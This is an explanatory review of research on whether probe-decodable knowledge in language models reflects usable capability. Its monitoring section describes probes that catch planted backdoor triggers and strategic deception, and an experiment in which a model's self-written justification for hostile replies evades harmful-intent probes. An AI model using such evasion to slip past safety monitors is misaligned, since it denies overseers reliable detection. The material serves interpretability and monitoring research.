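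In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on a probe for truth. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to judge factual statements incorrectly and used a sparse autoencoder to split its hidden states into features. They ranked the features by how heavily the probe weighted them, then by how strongly small changes in them moved the model's margin between "True" and "False". The two top-200 lists shared 22 features, compared with about two expected by chance.

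Removing 16 of the shared features flipped 13% of the model's answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that only the probe weighted heavily flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The difference was smaller on statements the researchers had not used to rank the features, where removing shared features flipped 12% of answers and removing probe-only features flipped 9%. The shared features were also likely to flip more answers because the researchers had selected them partly for their influence on the output.

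The direction of the flips matters more for judging hidden knowledge. Of 90 flips among 800 statements, 86 went from "True" to "False", and accuracy did not rise above its original 40%. The model used these features, but changing them pushed it towards "False" rather than towards the right answers.

A model may also use information that probes barely detect. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined a vision model that counts objects. Probes could recover little about the count from some middle-layer states, but replacing those states changed the model's prediction.

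### Recognising an answer and producing one

Ranking supplied answers is easier than producing one because the candidates narrow the search. A model that knows only that a company is German can pick Hamburg as its headquarters over Lyon, Porto and Turin, but could not name Hamburg unprompted.

The number of wrong answers also matters, because a model generating an answer has to select it over everything else it could write. A probe with an AUC of 0.95 ranks a right answer above one wrong answer 95% of the time. If the scores are independent and normally distributed with equal spread, the right answer ranks above all the wrong answers 88% of the time when there are three, but only 44% of the time when there are 99.

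In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models 150 invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, then tested whether the models could state each fact and whether they could judge a proposed answer. Models learned to judge answers before they could state them. When the researchers continued training on unrelated facts, the ability to state the original facts collapsed, while the ability to judge them declined more slowly. Later training can therefore leave a model better at recognizing a fact than at stating it, even when nothing in that training discourages the answer.

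The researchers also replaced some facts with new ones. The models then gave the new answers but accepted both the old and new answers as correct. A high score for one answer is therefore no evidence that the model would reject the alternatives.

Ordinary fine-tuning on real questions had a similar effect in *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026). Accuracy on open TriviaQA questions fell from 63.1% to 43.8%, while multiple-choice accuracy hardly changed. Some of the drop may come from wording, because answers had to match the reference exactly, and the correct first token was still the model's top choice about as often as before. Larger models also show a gap between answering and recognising. Calderon and colleagues found that reversing the order of a fact made questions harder for models to answer, but didn't make the answers harder to recognise among options.

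A low output probability does not always mean that a model is failing to produce what it knows. A model that accepts both "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" will usually write the more common term (example from *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, 2026).

*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) uses a test that falls between recognition and production. The test gives the model only the first token of the right answer, and the model has to produce the rest. The paper compares the result with what the model produces from wrong first tokens of the same kind and similar prior probability. The comparison matters because any plausible first token narrows the possible answers.

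### From one token to a proof or a program

A short answer contains little of what a longer task requires. A probe that labels a mathematical statement "true" could be right half the time by guessing, and even a correct label doesn't provide any step of a proof. Errors also accumulate over longer tasks. If a model gets each step right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes a 50-step task without error in about 36% of attempts.

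Davidson and colleagues separate this computational gap from the factual one. Checking a solution can take much less work than finding it, so a model may recognise a correct program that it has never stored and could not write. *UQ* (2025) reports that models' ability to check answers to hard questions grew faster than their ability to generate them. If that continues, a stronger model's ability to recognise a correct answer will be an even poorer guide to whether it can produce one.

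Ravulapalli and Chadha found that values a program computes are also harder to decode than values written in the prompt. On real Python code, probes on four models identified a variable's final value about as often as guessing among the values in the prompt would. On a task about the contents of boxes, probes recovered the initial contents 54% to 87% of the time but the updated contents at most 29%. Probes did better on simpler programs, where they recovered the right value on many of the trials that six models got wrong, but they never outperformed the models' own output scores.

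For a proof or a program, then, the convincing test is to have the model write it and to check the result.

### How the gap grows during training

In their main experiment, Ravulapalli and Chadha tested Pythia-1.4B at checkpoints saved during its pretraining, using the test that pairs six names with six tasks. At each checkpoint, they compared the model's answers with a probe's. When the two differed, they pushed the hidden state from the model's answer towards the probe's, which did not require knowing the correct answer. For comparison, they also pushed it towards the correct answer and in a random direction. These steering runs used slightly different sets of errors from the probe measurements.

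| Training step | Model correct | Probe correct on the model's errors | Errors repaired, push towards probe's answer | Errors repaired, push towards supplied answer | Errors repaired, random push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18% | 23% | 1% | 3% | 2% |
| 8,000 | 20% | 23% | 19% | 80% | 4% |
| 32,000 | 24% | 51% | – | – | – |
| 143,000 | 32% | 83% | 64% | 89% | 8% |

Up to step 8,000, the probe did little better on the model's errors than the 17% expected from guessing, and the large gap opened afterwards. A second implementation, run on every public checkpoint, found that probe accuracy rose from 26% to 97% while the model's accuracy reached only 61%. The gap widened by about 18 points with each tenfold increase in training. There was no detectable difference in when the two accuracies began to rise, but the probe was already above chance at the first checkpoint, so its accuracy could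 have started rising first.

At step 8,000, pushing towards the supplied answer repaired 80% of errors, although the probe could find the right answer in only 23%. So researchers can make a model give an answer that they have no evidence it encoded. Steering towards the probe's answer is more informative because that answer comes from the hidden states. It lowered overall accuracy from 25.5% to 23.8% at step 8,000 and raised it from 32.3% to 75.3% at the end. Much of this improvement may come from the probe choosing better targets, but Ravulapalli and Chadha did not save the data needed to separate that from a change in how the model responds to steering.

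Even the final gap does not show that the output scores lacked the answer. The researchers trained one classifier on the last hidden state and another on the scores of the 25 possible tasks, then tested both on prompts with new wording. On the final model's errors, the hidden-state classifier was right 14% of the time and the score classifier 18%, with no detectable difference in their losses. Both had only 20 training examples per task, so the comparison could have missed a real advantage for the hidden states.

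### Monitoring what a model does not say

A probe can be useful even if nobody can get the model to state the knowledge the probe detects. A developer with access to the hidden states can run the probe on each response and send suspicious ones for review. This requires the probe's score to track falsehood or deception reliably in deployment, whether or not the model uses the information itself.

*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) cites two successes with probes. MacDiarmid and colleagues detected models with deliberately planted triggers at AUCs above 0.99, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues detected strategic deception in a 70-billion-parameter model at AUCs of 0.96 to 0.999. Probes would still raise many false alarms if deception were rare. If one response in 1,000 is deceptive, and a probe flags 95% of the deceptive responses and 1% of the rest, only about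 9% of its alarms are correct. Reviewing those alarms would nevertheless take far less work than reviewing every response.

Haralambiev argues that such probes depend on a conflict between what a model represents as true and what it outputs, so they have nothing to detect if training changes the belief along with the behaviour. To test this, Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B to respond with hostility to questions about weight. One gave the hostile reply directly, and the other first wrote a justification that presented hostility as protecting the user. The direct version was hostile in response to 97% of such questions and the justifying version to 95%. At layers 16 to 21, a probe for harmful intent flagged the direct version 96% of the time and the justifying version 21%. A second probe, which read the state just before the final answer, flagged the direct version 100% of the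 time and the justifying version 0%.

The experiment is weaker evidence about belief than these rates suggest. The intent probe also flagged the harmless original model 33% of the time at the same layers and 83% at layers 10 to 15. The justifying version scored about 10 on the second probe, where honest examples averaged 1, so its states lay far outside the range used to calibrate the probe. When Haralambiev supplied a justification the model had not written, the same probe flagged it every time. A model's own text can therefore make a probe fail, but the cause may be unusual wording rather than a changed belief.

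Haralambiev also offers a proof that no efficient probe can detect such a model if the rule that triggers its behaviour is as unpredictable as a cryptographic function. A question about weight is far more predictable than that, so the theorem does not explain the experiment. The proof also assumes that anyone could compute the activations from the input alone. But a model that acts on a secret rule has to compute whether the rule applies, and a probe may be able to read the result from its activations.

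The objection still limits what a failed search for hidden knowledge can show. If post-training taught a model to represent a false answer as true, a deception probe would have no deception to detect. A probe for the original fact might still succeed, since Davidson and colleagues' models continued to accept old answers after learning new ones.

### A graded standard

These distinctions suggest six tests, each of which permits a different claim.

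| Test | What passing permits a researcher to say | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| A probe finds the answer on held-out topics | The hidden states contain information about correctness that carries over to new subjects | Chance performance on new topics |
| It beats output probabilities and text-only classifiers | The states contain information that these measures miss | A classifier on the output scores or the text does equally well |
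| Its lead over the output is larger than in the base model | Post-training widened the gap | An equal gap in the base model under the same prompts |
| Changing the encoded information changes the answers | The model uses the information | Random changes of the same size have as much effect |
| An intervention recovers answers without harming others | Someone with access to the model's internals can obtain the answers | It breaks as many answers as it repairs, or works only where its training labels supplied the answer |
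| The model produces the answers in ordinary use | Users can obtain them | The gain disappears on new questions or with ordinary wording |

A model can fail the comparison with the base model and still pass every other test, because that comparison concerns the cause of the gap between what the model encodes and what it outputs. The tests are therefore not cumulative.

Researchers can test decoding more strictly by changing one detail that reverses the correct answer. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) says that a state encodes an answer only if the readout also reverses and control readouts stay at chance. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) ask that a recovery method beat prompting and fine-tuning without degrading other abilities. They also warn that findings about single tokens may not transfer to longer text.

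### A verdict on an invented model

Suppose an 8-billion-parameter chat model answers 600 of 1,000 history questions correctly and 400 wrongly. Researchers train a probe on other historical periods and get these hypothetical results.

| Test | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out topics | Probe AUC of 0.86 | Pass |
| Output and text baselines | AUC of 0.78 from output probabilities and 0.58 from text alone; the probe leads the output by 0.08 (interval 0.05 to 0.11) | Pass |
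| Base model | The probe leads the output by 0.07; the difference between the two leads is 0.01 (interval −0.03 to 0.05) | Fail |
| Causal use | Removing the probe's direction spoils 84 of the 600 right answers; removing a random one spoils 12 | Pass |
| Recovery without harm | Steering repairs 70 of the 400 errors and breaks 55 of the 600 right answers | Fail |
| Ordinary use | When a user asks it to reason first, the model corrects 72 errors and loses 12 right answers | Pass for a minority |

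The hidden states hold information about the right answers that the output probabilities do not reflect, and the model uses at least some of it. The evidence does not show that post-training hid this information, because the base model has nearly the same gap between its hidden states and its output probabilities. The evidence also does not show that steering reliably recovers the answers, because chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 70 to 55 about one time in five.

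The usable capability demonstrated so far is the 66% accuracy the model reaches when it reasons before answering. The probe's AUC of 0.86 measures how well the probe ranks supplied answers, so it is not an alternative estimate of that capability. For the 328 errors that reasoning did not correct, the researchers can claim that some of the right answers are decodable, but not that the model could give them. Fine-tuning on a few examples from other periods could change this conclusion if it led the model to answer many of these questions correctly without getting others wrong that it now gets right.

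The same probe could still be worth deploying as a monitor. Suppose it flags 180 of the model's 400 wrong answers and 30 of its 600 right ones, while a threshold on the output probabilities that also flags 30 right answers catches only 116 wrong ones. With the probe, the developer would catch 64 more errors but could not correct any of them.
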